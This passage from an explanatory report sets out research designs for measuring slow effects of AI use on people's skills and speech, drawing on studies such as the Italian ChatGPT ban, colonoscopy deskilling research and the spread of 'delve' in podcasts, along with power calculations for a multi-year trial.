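Following one generation as it ages makes it hard to separate the effects of age from those of the period. The OECD compared the literacy of pupils who took PISA in 2009 with that of adults born from 1992 to 1994 who later took its adult tests. In England and Norway, this generation's literacy was clearly higher at around 30 than at 15. In Hungary and Korea, it rose in early adulthood but had returned to about its age-15 level by around 30. Koreans may lose literacy in their late twenties, or recent years may have lowered literacy among Koreans of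 every age. The data can't show which, because people born in 1993 turned 30 only in 2023.

Even a survey that tested every age in every year would leave some ambiguity. Suppose scores change by a points for each year of age, p points for each calendar year, and c points for each later year of birth:

score = a × age + p × period + c × cohort

Because age − period + cohort is always zero, we can add any number to both a and c and subtract the same number from p without changing any predicted score. If people of all ages score the same in any given year, but the average falls by 2 points each year, the cause could be a pure period effect (p = −2). It could equally be that people lose 2 points with each year of ageing and each birth cohort starts 2 points below the previous year's (a = −2 and c = −2). These two explanations predict very different futures for a child born today.

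This ambiguity affects only steady trends, so researchers can still detect a sudden change in trend. If scores at every age were stable until 2023 and then began to fall, ageing and steady differences between generations couldn't explain the fall. But a slow effect of AI would change the trend gradually, which is harder to detect, and other things that changed after 2022 could also affect scores.

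### Following the same people

Researchers can use a panel study to see whether a person's AI use rose before or after their skill fell. They can also separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Adding a panel to PISA is feasible, since Australia has followed several earlier PISA samples into adulthood.

Suppose an employer tests its staff's unaided writing every year. Marek uses AI for about ten hours a week and typically scores 480, while Ines uses it for two hours and typically scores 520. Each of them scores slightly higher than usual the year after using AI more than usual. Comparing Marek with Ines suggests that AI makes people's unaided writing worse. Comparing each person's scores from year to year suggests instead that AI helps, and that Marek uses it more because he has always found writing harder.

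In 2015, Ellen Hamaker and colleagues proposed a model that keeps these two comparisons apart, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It divides each measurement into three parts:

AI use = everyone's average that year + the person's usual distance from the average + this year's departure from the person's usual level

It divides skill in the same way. For person i in year t:

A(i,t) = m(t) + u(i) + a(i,t)

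S(i,t) = n(t) + v(i) + s(i,t)

A is AI use and S is skill. The terms u(i) and v(i) are the random intercepts, which capture how each person usually differs from others. The averages m(t) and n(t) absorb whatever affects everyone equally in a given year, such as practice at the test. The model then uses this year's departures to predict next year's:

s(i,t+1) = b × s(i,t) + g × a(i,t) + error

a(i,t+1) = c × a(i,t) + h × s(i,t) + error

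The number g measures how skill changes after a year of unusually high AI use, and h measures how AI use changes after a year of unusually high skill. If g is −0.5 points per weekly hour and Marek uses AI four hours a week more than usual this year, the model predicts that his score next year will be 2 points lower than it would otherwise be. h can be negative at the same time, which would mean that people use AI more after a year in which they wrote badly.

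Researchers need at least three rounds of testing to estimate this model, and the tests have to measure the same thing in every round. The model also doesn't remove confounders that change over time. If Marek has a sick child one year, he may use more AI and practice careful writing less, and researchers could mistakenly attribute the result to AI.

The model has a more basic weakness when effects are slow and cumulative. Ruth's use of AI hardly varies from her usual level, so her data contribute almost nothing to the estimate of g. Any harm that AI had done her before the study began would be included in v(i) as if it were a lasting personal trait. A study could therefore find a g of zero even though years of steady use had harmed people.

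Researchers could address this by estimating a separate trend for each person and checking whether heavy users improve or decline faster than light users. That would detect a gradual loss in someone like Ruth. But it again compares different kinds of people, and heavy users may have changed differently even without AI. Recruiting people before they start using AI would help most, although few people in rich countries have yet to start.

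### When skill affects later AI use

People who write badly have more reason to use AI, so skill in one year influences AI use in the next. But earlier AI use may have influenced that skill. This is called time-varying confounding, and ordinary adjustment can't correct for it.

A hypothetical survey follows 2,000 new employees for two years. Half use AI heavily in the first year and half use it lightly, for reasons unrelated to their ability. After a year, 60% of the heavy users are weak writers, compared with 40% of the light users. In the second year, 80% of weak writers use AI heavily, but only 20% of strong writers do. At the end, weak writers score 40 and strong writers score 60. AI use in the second year has no effect on these scores.

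The true effect of heavy use in both years is a loss of 4 points. If everyone used AI heavily in both years, 60% would be weak writers and the average score would be 48. If everyone used it lightly, 40% would be weak writers and the average score would be 52.

Comparing people who were heavy users in both years with people who were light users in both years gives averages of 43 and 57, a loss of 14 points. This estimate is far too large, because weak writers tended to become heavy users in the second year. Comparing only people whose writing was equally good after the first year gives a difference of zero, which is also wrong, because it removes the harm that AI did in that year.

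Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues developed, solve this problem by giving some people more weight than others. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability that they would use AI as they did, given their earlier skill and AI use. A strong writer had a 20% chance of becoming a heavy user in the second year, so each one who did gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and also represents strong writers who didn't. A weak writer who became a heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

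| | Weak writers | Strong writers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use in both years, unweighted | 480 | 80 | 43 |
| Heavy use in both years, weighted | 600 | 400 | 48 |
| Light use in both years, unweighted | 80 | 480 | 57 |
| Light use in both years, weighted | 400 | 600 | 52 |

Weighting recovers the true loss of 4 points. In a longer study, researchers multiply the weights across years:

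weight = 1/P(year 1 use) × 1/P(year 2 use given earlier skill and use) × …

In this example, first-year use was unrelated to ability, so the table leaves out its weight, which would be the same for everyone. Researchers can use the weighted data to estimate how final skill depends on the number of years of heavy use.

The method works only if the researchers have measured everything that influences both AI use and later skill. If ambitious employees avoid AI and also practise more at home, and the researchers haven't measured ambition, the answer will still be wrong. The researchers also have to estimate the probabilities correctly, which is hard if people misreport how much they use AI.

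People with similar histories must also include heavy and light users. In an office where every weak writer uses AI, no weighting can show how weak writers would do without it. If one weak writer in a hundred doesn't use it, the weighting counts that person as a hundred people, and that person having one bad day could distort the result. Finally, "heavy use" has to mean much the same thing for everyone. Asking for comments on a draft and asking for a finished email could have opposite effects, and Ruth would learn little about either from their average.

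These methods make better use of the data, but they can't prove that nothing important is missing. Researchers could draw stronger conclusions if something outside people's control, such as a school ban, changed their AI use.

### The screen-time dispute

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether screens make teenagers unhappy, and it shows how much conclusions can depend on the analysis. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) used three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Other researchers had used two of the same surveys to argue that screens were doing serious harm.

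Anyone analysing such a survey has to decide which questions measure well-being, which measure screen use, and which background factors to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski counted more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices in the British survey alone. They ran thousands of analyses across the three surveys and plotted all the results, a method called specification curve analysis. Some analyses linked screen use to lower well-being, some linked it to higher well-being, and some showed no link.

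The link between screen use and well-being was typically negative but tiny. Screen use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Eating potatoes had a nearly as negative link with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that the analyses combined social media with television and girls with boys, and adjusted for things that screen use might affect. In a later paper, Twenge, Haidt and others used the same method but looked at social media separately, and found a considerably stronger link with poor mental health among girls.

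The critics had a good point about averaging. Running every possible analysis shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, but not which analysis is right. An average over 600 million combinations gives the most weight to the topics with the most questions in the survey. And if unhappiness leads teenagers to use their phones more, all the analyses could be biased in the same direction.

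Panel data narrowed the dispute but did not end it. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) followed British teenagers from year to year and separated changes within each person from differences between people. It found effects that were small at best and ran in both directions, since life satisfaction also predicted later social media use. The results differed between boys and girls and still depended on the method of analysis.

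Research on AI faces the same problem. From the PISA data, one analyst could accurately report that pupils who draft with AI every day are 28 points behind non-users, another that weekly users who want help with learning do just as well as non-users, and a third that AI users in Thailand are 24 points ahead. A long study of Ruth and her colleagues should therefore specify its main comparison, including the kind of AI use, the skill and the factors to adjust for, before collecting any results. The researchers could then also publish the alternative analyses and give the data to a second team that expects the opposite answer.

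## What can bans, launches and uneven rollouts show?

Surveys compare people who chose how much to use AI. Sometimes a government, hospital or school district makes that choice for them. If its reasons are unrelated to what researchers want to measure, the decision creates a natural experiment, and researchers can compare people it affected with people it didn't.

### Comparing two changes

Suppose a school district bans AI. Its pupils averaged 500 on a reading test before the ban and average 498 a year later, so the ban seems to have achieved nothing. But in similar districts without a ban, the average fell from 500 to 494. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

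(498 − 500) − (494 − 500) = −2 − (−6) = +4

On this estimate, the ban left pupils 4 points better off than they would have been without it. The districts don't have to start at the same level, because the method compares only how much each one changed.

The estimate is correct only if the district would also have lost 6 points without the ban. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the districts followed the same trend in earlier years. If this district had already been gaining 2 points a year on the others, half of the estimated effect would be the old trend continuing.

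The ban also has to reduce pupils' use of AI. Suppose the share who use AI for schoolwork falls from 60% to 40% in the district and stays at 60% elsewhere. If the ban affects only the fifth of pupils who stop, they must have gained an average of 4/0.2 = 20 points to raise the overall average by 4. If nobody stops, something else must have caused the 4-point gain.

The estimate isolates the ban's effect only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes in just one of the groups. If the district hired reading tutors in the same year, the estimate would combine the tutors' effect with the ban's.

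The estimate is also accurate only if there is little spillover, which happens when a treatment affects people who are supposed to go without it. Suppose AI caused the whole 6-point fall in the other districts, and also caused the 2-point fall in the district with the ban, because teachers there used it to write poor worksheets. The estimated effect would then be only 4 points, when the actual effect in the other districts was 6.

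### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The study followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

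During the ban, the rate at which Italian developers took up new programming languages fell by 8.4% relative to the rate in the other two countries. The evidence for this is weak, because the fall isn't statistically significant and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 1%. After access returned, the rate was about 1% above its level before the ban, which is not a detectable change.

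Bonabi and colleagues checked for parallel trends and found no significant differences between the countries in the weeks before the ban. But the weekly figures for new languages were noisy, ranging from 12% below to 16% above the figure for the last week before the ban. A check this imprecise could easily miss a difference in trend as large as the effect.

It's also unclear how many Italians went without ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived drop in output after the ban, and attributed the recovery to users getting round the block, drawing on data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues think evasion mattered little, because their results were similar in the first week alone, before many people had probably found a way round the ban. If some people did evade it, the true effect of losing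 ChatGPT would be larger than the estimate.

The estimated effect also depends on the period studied. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers' code output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the newest users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it. Bonabi and colleagues report that this comparison showed no significant overall effect, and that less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT.

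Even a precise estimate of programming language uptake wouldn't measure unaided skill. Bonabi and colleagues counted a language as new when it first appeared in a developer's public projects, so a program ChatGPT wrote in a language the developer could barely read would count. The number of new languages could then fall during a ban because developers could no longer have ChatGPT write code in unfamiliar languages, even if they were learning as much as before. It could also fall because they had lost a good way to learn, which is closer to how Bonabi and colleagues interpret it.

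Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban can't show much about the effects of using it for years. Italian developers had been able to use ChatGPT for only four months when the ban began, so any slow loss or gain in skill would have barely started. The study also has no group that never had ChatGPT, since people in France and Portugal had it throughout. It therefore measures the effect of losing a useful tool, not how using it had changed people's skills.

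### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system switched itself on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

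The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study has no clinics that went without AI, so it isn't a difference-in-differences study. Randomizing by date made the patients examined with and without AI after its introduction similar to each other, but it didn't make either group similar to the patients examined before AI was introduced.

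Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. That may be right, but the count covers only diagnostic examinations. If the doctors had been doing many screening examinations until January, their total workload may have risen much less.

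A change in the patients seems to be a more serious problem. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was slightly younger, which should lower the rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, for whether patients were over 60, and for whether they had symptoms such as bleeding, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of patients had come for a colonoscopy. People who had been waiting for months may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas.

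The examinations done with AI suggest that something else changed too. With AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which AI raised detection by 8 points on average, so the rate should have risen. They suggest that those trials exaggerate AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. But that wouldn't explain why the Polish doctors' detection rate with AI was lower than their earlier rate without it. They may have become less careful whether AI was on or off, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

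Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the AI does and focus on other parts of the job. In their published reply, the Polish researchers say their work generates a hypothesis rather than providing a definitive answer.

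A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
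| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of 2. The less experienced doctors may have kept a little of their improvement, or just improved with time, since their last phase came well over a year after their first.

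The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less alert while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result would be a real but temporary carryover effect. The Norwegian study also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish doctors may have been missing.

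Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, though they could have improved for other reasons in that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Researchers could have tested the Polish result more convincingly by adding clinics that had no AI. The suspension of screening affected the whole country, so subtracting the change in detection at those clinics should have removed most of the suspension's effect.

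### ChatGPT's favourite words

ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, so its launch created no obvious comparison group of people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares words instead. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more often than people did. If people were picking up its vocabulary, those words should have become more common in speech after the November 2022 launch, while words it used about as often as people did should have followed their earlier trends.

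The data in the current version of the paper run to April 2026 and cover 824,634 podcast episodes, which a program had screened for unscripted conversation. For each favoured word, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before the launch. They left out close synonyms to avoid spillover between words. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes rarer, and using it for comparison would exaggerate the rise of "delve".

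In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false, earlier launch dates, they found no such rise. "Delve" rose less in education and business podcasts and declined slightly in sports podcasts.

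*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar pattern in 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, compared with 3% for their synonyms. However, "realm" and "crucial", which are also associated with AI, became rarer. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the rise or the language was changing anyway.

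Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each thing, the chatbot used one of two possible words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People copy each other's words to a similar extent, so the effect isn't specific to AI, and three minutes is a short delay. But the experiment makes it more plausible that chatbots caused some of the change in podcasts.

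Together, these results are good evidence that AI can change how people talk when they aren't using it, but they don't show that people think differently. "Delve into" and "explore" mean nearly the same thing, so switching between them doesn't mean someone has changed their mind. Ruth might start calling her colleagues "meticulous" without checking claims more carefully herself.

The later history of "delve" is another reason for caution. Its use in podcasts peaked in mid-2024 and then dropped, ending 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. By then newer models were using it less, and it had become known as a sign of AI writing, so some speakers probably avoided it. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common. People can drop a word once it embarrasses them, but they may not notice a change in their values, and we can't assume it would reverse as easily.

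Researchers could measure thinking more directly by tracking, for example, how often speakers consider an opposing view or which reasons they give for a policy. They would still be measuring what people say in public. Researchers would also need years of records from before the launch, which exist for podcasts but not for most people's private opinions.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook's early history made a much better natural experiment than ChatGPT's launch. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two years or so, and at first students could join only if their college had it. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates it arrived at each college with a large national survey of students' health.

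"Social Media and Mental Health" (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This effect is small, but it is an average over all students at a college, whether or not they joined. That makes it similar to an intention-to-treat effect, and it avoids the bias that would arise from comparing users with non-users, since unhappy students may use Facebook more.

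The staggered arrival helps to rule out other causes. A recession or a war would have affected students everywhere. Another influence on mental health could have produced the same pattern only if it had reached hundreds of colleges in the same order as Facebook. More selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, but the method subtracts any steady difference between them and the rest.

Braghieri and colleagues also found larger effects among students who had access for more semesters. This makes the study especially relevant to cumulative effects, although their size is easy to get wrong when colleges got access at different times. Suppose Facebook adds 2 points to students' symptom scores each year a college has it, and nothing else changes.

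| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that gets Facebook in year 2 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| College that gets Facebook in year 3 | 50 | 50 | 52 |

In year 2, the comparison gives the right answer, because symptoms rise by 2 points at the first college and don't change at the second. In year 3, a careless analyst might use the first college as the comparison group for the second. Symptoms rise by 2 points at both, so Facebook seems to have no effect. The first college is a bad comparison because Facebook's effect there is still growing. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each college only with colleges that don't have Facebook yet, and Braghieri and colleagues got similar results with methods that do so.

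The study is limited because students reported their own symptoms and the Facebook of 2004 was very different from today's social media. The comparison also ended once every college had Facebook, so the study can't show the effects of ten years of use. AI companies could make a similar comparison possible by releasing a new feature to some universities a year before others, ideally choosing the early ones at random.

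### The school bans of September 2026

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of AI for a year. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that New York City stopped all use through eighth grade, which affects about 600,000 children. High school students can still use some approved tools. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles banned generative AI on district devices for all its pupils, roughly 378,000. Both districts had banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but New York reversed its policy within months and Los Angeles was considering a looser one by August 2023.

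Most other districts have no ban, so researchers can use them for comparison, and schools already test pupils regularly. But these bans may not change pupils' AI use very much. Los Angeles has installed software that blocks AI on pupils' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), but pupils can still open ChatGPT at home on their own devices (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*).

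Suppose the ban leads one pupil in ten to stop using AI for schoolwork, and this raises each of their scores by 10 points. The district's average would rise by only 1 point, on a test with a standard deviation of 100. The ban might also remove helpful uses of AI and leave harmful ones. If pupils lose an AI maths tutor that their teacher supervised but keep the chatbot that does their homework, scores could fall, even though reducing the chatbot use would have raised them.

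New York limited screens at the same time. Most children up to second grade no longer use their own devices in class, and Taitt reports daily limits of 30 minutes for grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for middle school in *No AI until high school*. If reading improves, less screen time could be the reason. Pupils will still take tests on computers, so less practice with the devices could also lower their scores. Comparing eighth-graders with ninth-graders wouldn't separate the effects of AI from those of screens, because both sets of rules change between those grades. Los Angeles has much the same problem, because it restricted screen time earlier in the summer.

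The evidence will be weaker than the number of pupils makes it look. Hundreds of thousands of children are affected, but only two districts made the decision, and districts' scores diverge every year for ordinary reasons such as a new reading course. If these yearly differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, a gap of 4 points or more between a district with a ban and the average of the others would arise by chance nearly one year in five, however many pupils took the test.

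Parents in both cities campaigned for tighter rules, so families there may also have been cutting down on AI at home, independently of the ban. If so, part of any difference in scores would be due to that rather than the ban.

The bans could still produce useful evidence if researchers act while they last. Researchers need to ask pupils in these and similar districts how much they use AI at home and at school, and for what. They should compare New York with other districts in its state, which use the same tests and have had the same smartphone ban since 2025. If the city lifts its AI ban in 2027 but keeps the screen limits, researchers could isolate the effect of AI more easily. A district could learn more by choosing at random which of its schools restrict AI. But one school year is a short time for a cumulative effect to appear, and a result near zero would mean little if pupils had kept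 using AI at home.

### Changes that reach everyone

Every comparison between people subtracts whatever they have in common. If AI affects people who don't use it as well as those who do, then:

change in users = shared change + effect of their own use

change in non-users = shared change

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users, which leaves only the effect of people's own use. Suppose AI has made office writing so uniform that everyone copies the same style. On a test of how varied people's unaided writing is, users' scores fall by 10 points, and the scores of non-users, who read AI-assisted emails all day, fall by 7. The method gives an effect of 3 points, although AI caused the whole 10-point fall. If non-users' scores had also fallen by 10, it would give an effect of zero.

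The same could happen with values. Ruth's newspaper, her employer's training course and her friends' advice may all draw on a few similar chatbots. Her opinions could shift along with everyone else's even if she never asked a chatbot about politics. A repeated survey or a test like PISA could detect a shared change, but neither could easily show that AI caused it.

A longer delay between groups can help. Researchers can also compare outcomes instead of people, as Yakura and colleagues did. They could detect a change in the use of "delve" even if every speaker had been exposed to ChatGPT, because they compared it with words that ChatGPT didn't favour. Researchers could compare skills that people often hand to AI, such as drafting a letter, with skills they rarely hand over, such as calming an angry customer on the phone. This works only if AI doesn't affect the second kind of skill. If AI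 made everyone a little less patient, they might get worse at both, and the comparison would again show no effect.

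## What study could detect a small change over years?

The most convincing study would randomly vary how much people use AI, follow them for several years, and test them without it. Ruth's insurer could take part, but only alongside other employers, because a single company is unlikely to have enough staff.

### Who takes part and what chance decides

The researchers might recruit office workers at 50 companies. They would need both experienced people like Ruth, who could lose a skill, and new graduates, who might never acquire it, and should plan to analyse the two separately. Everyone should agree to take part and sit the first tests before learning which group they have been assigned to. Otherwise the assignment could influence who joins or how hard they try on those tests.

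Chance could then decide any of four things, and each answers a different question.

| What chance decides | What the trial would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | The effect of having AI at all | People without it can use their own phones |
| When access starts | The effect of having AI for longer | The clean comparison ends when the second group starts |
| Type of assistant | Whether an assistant that comments on drafts affects people differently from one that writes them | Both groups use AI, so any effect they share cancels out |
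| Encouragement to use less | The effect of cutting back, among people who respond | Many people won't respond |

Forbidding one group to use AI for three years would give the simplest comparison, but it is impractical. An employer can't monitor everyone's phone and would lose whatever time AI saves. People willing to give up AI for that long are also unusual, so the results might not apply to others.

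To encourage staff without forcing them, the insurer could offer a random half of them a small monthly bonus for writing their own first drafts two days a week. Some would ignore the offer, but an intention-to-treat comparison would still be fair because the offers would be assigned at random.

Dividing the result by the share of people who changed their habits gives the effect on those people. If the offer leads 30% to cut back and raises the group's average by 0.03 SD, the effect on the 30% is 0.03/0.30 = 0.10 SD. The calculation assumes the offer affects writing only by changing AI use. A monthly reminder to draft your own emails might also make people take more care over their writing, so the comparison group should get monthly reminders about something else, such as taking breaks.

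Delayed access suits places that are only now introducing AI, because everyone gets it eventually and employers and schools often can't train everybody at once. *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, by Bartos, Cahlikova and colleagues, describes a trial of this kind with 124 Czech and Slovak schools and about 3,600 pupils aged 13 and 14. The trial randomly assigned schools to get an AI tool in early 2026 or to wait until September, after the final tests. The treated classes were to use it for 15 to 60 minutes a week for three months.

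Bartos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure long-term effects cleanly, because the schools that waited now have the tool too. They hope the early schools will keep using it more, which would leave a smaller difference to study.

A longer delay would help, and comparing the groups could remain useful after the delay ended. Suppose AI use lowers unaided writing scores by 0.03 SD a year without fading, and one group starts two years before the other. The gap reaches 0.06 SD and stays there, because the early group always has two more years of use. If the effect levels off instead, as in most versions of the build-up model, the gap closes as the late group's scores fall to the early group's level.

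Ruth's colleagues have used AI for years, so for them the trial would have to rely on encouragement. The trial could also randomly assign new employees different types of assistant, since they have no old habits with the company's software.

### What to test and when

Researchers should name in advance one supervised writing test, taken without AI, as the main outcome. Other tests can show whether people have improved at other skills, such as spotting a wrong policy number in an AI draft.

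| Time | What people do |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Two unaided writing tests, one test with AI, and questionnaires on values and particular opinions |
| Every six months for three years | A short withdrawal test and a few questions about dependence |
| End of year three | The full set of tests again |
| One, six and twelve months after the bonus ends | The unaided test again |

Testing each person twice at the start reduces random error. To limit practice effects, each person could take a randomly chosen subset of the six-monthly tests. Everyone should earn a reward for doing well.

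The tests after the bonus ends show whether the effect lasts. By then, most people will probably have gone back to using AI as much as the comparison group. If those who cut back still write better a year later, the three years of practice had a lasting benefit. If their lead disappears within a month, the bonus probably did little more than keep them in practice. Testing at three points also gives a rough estimate of how fast the effect fades.

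### How many people the trial needs

Even if AI had no effect, the averages of two groups would usually differ by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level (80% power). This requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach significance plus 0.84 so that 80% of trials reach it.

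A test at the start makes the comparison more precise, because it accounts for some of the differences between people. If it correlates with the final test at r, it explains r² of the variation and leaves 1 − r². The number of people needed in each group is therefore:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²)/δ²

Here δ is the effect in SD.

| Effect to detect | No baseline test (r = 0) | Good baseline test (r = 0.8) |
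|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 SD, as in the eight-week covert persuasion trial | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.10 SD, but only 30% of people change their AI use | 17,400 | 6,300 |

Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people. Encouragement trials need large samples because people who don't respond to the encouragement dilute the average effect. If only 30% respond, the average effect falls from 0.10 to 0.03 SD, and the trial needs about 11 times as many people (1/0.3²).

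A correlation of 0.8 is also optimistic for tests taken three years apart. At 0.6, the required number of participants rises from 565 to about 1,000. A larger bonus might be a better use of money than more participants, since raising the response from 30% to 60% would cut the required number to a quarter.

The formula assumes that chance assigns each person separately. In an office, the researchers might prefer to assign whole teams, because colleagues read and copy each other's emails. But people in the same team also share a manager and a workload, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 people from different teams. The required number grows by:

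1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of a team and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. For teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, this is 1.95, so 6,300 people per group becomes about 12,300.

Trial results can be imprecise even when many institutions take part. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes whose teachers had designed AI tools for them with classes that had none. The comparison relied mostly on supervised paper exams. Students in the AI classes gained 0.32 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.59. A trial with this standard error, 0.13 SD, has 80% power only for effects of about 0.36 SD or more and would usually miss an effect of 0.10 SD.

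### When people drop out

Three years is long enough for many people to change jobs or lose interest. If a quarter leave, the researchers need to start with about 8,400 people per group to finish with 6,300. Participants drop out of short trials too. Ghahramani (2026) describes an eight-week trial of a Google AI tutor with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Contractor and Reyes report that the analysis covered 1,423 of them, so nearly a fifth were missing.

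Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who drop out but doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. Suppose 80% of the comparison group take the final test but only 70% of the encouraged group do, perhaps because weak writers got tired of drafting their own emails. On a test with an SD of 100, the comparison group averages 500 and the encouraged group averages 505. Some or all of that 5-point lead could come from the missing weak writers.

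Researchers can't know what the missing people would have scored, but they can calculate how much those scores could change the result. The economist David Lee proposed a method that trims the group with fewer dropouts. Here, one in eight of the people who stayed in the comparison group (10 of every 80) would have left if encouraged. If those people were the best writers, removing the top eighth lowers the comparison average to about 476, and the effect is +29. If they were the worst, removing the bottom eighth raises the average to about 524, and the effect is −19.

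So the true effect could be from −19 to +29 points, even before allowing for random error. If 79% of the encouraged group had stayed, the range would have been about 2 to 8 points. When the effect is small, having similar dropout in both groups matters more than keeping dropout low. The method assumes that encouragement made some people leave but kept nobody who would otherwise have left, and its estimate applies only to people who would have stayed in either group. Bartos and colleagues plan to use it if their two groups lose different shares of pupils.

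The researchers could narrow the range by picking a few hundred dropouts at random and paying them well to take the last test. Their scores would show roughly how the other dropouts would have scored.

### Changing habits and changing models

The trial depends on a lasting difference in AI use between the groups. Suppose 40% of the encouraged group cut back, and 10% of the comparison group do so for their own reasons, a difference of 30 percentage points. If a newspaper scare about AI raises the comparison group's figure to 25%, the difference halves and the trial needs four times as many people. The difference can also shrink in a trial that delays access, because people waiting for the company's tool may use a free one at home. Researchers should check the difference in use every few months and be ready to raise the bonus.

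New models will also replace old ones several times in three years. The researchers could recruit a new set of people each year and assign them to groups the same way. If a year of cutting back helps the 2029 recruits more than it helped the 2027 recruits, newer models may be having a different effect, although the recruits may differ too. The researchers could also give each new model to a random half of the participants three months before the rest.

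If researchers are comparing types of assistant, the difference in how the assistants behave matters more than which model they use. An assistant that comments on drafts has to keep doing so after every update, which the researchers could check by giving it a fixed set of requests.

### Is it fair to withhold or assign AI?

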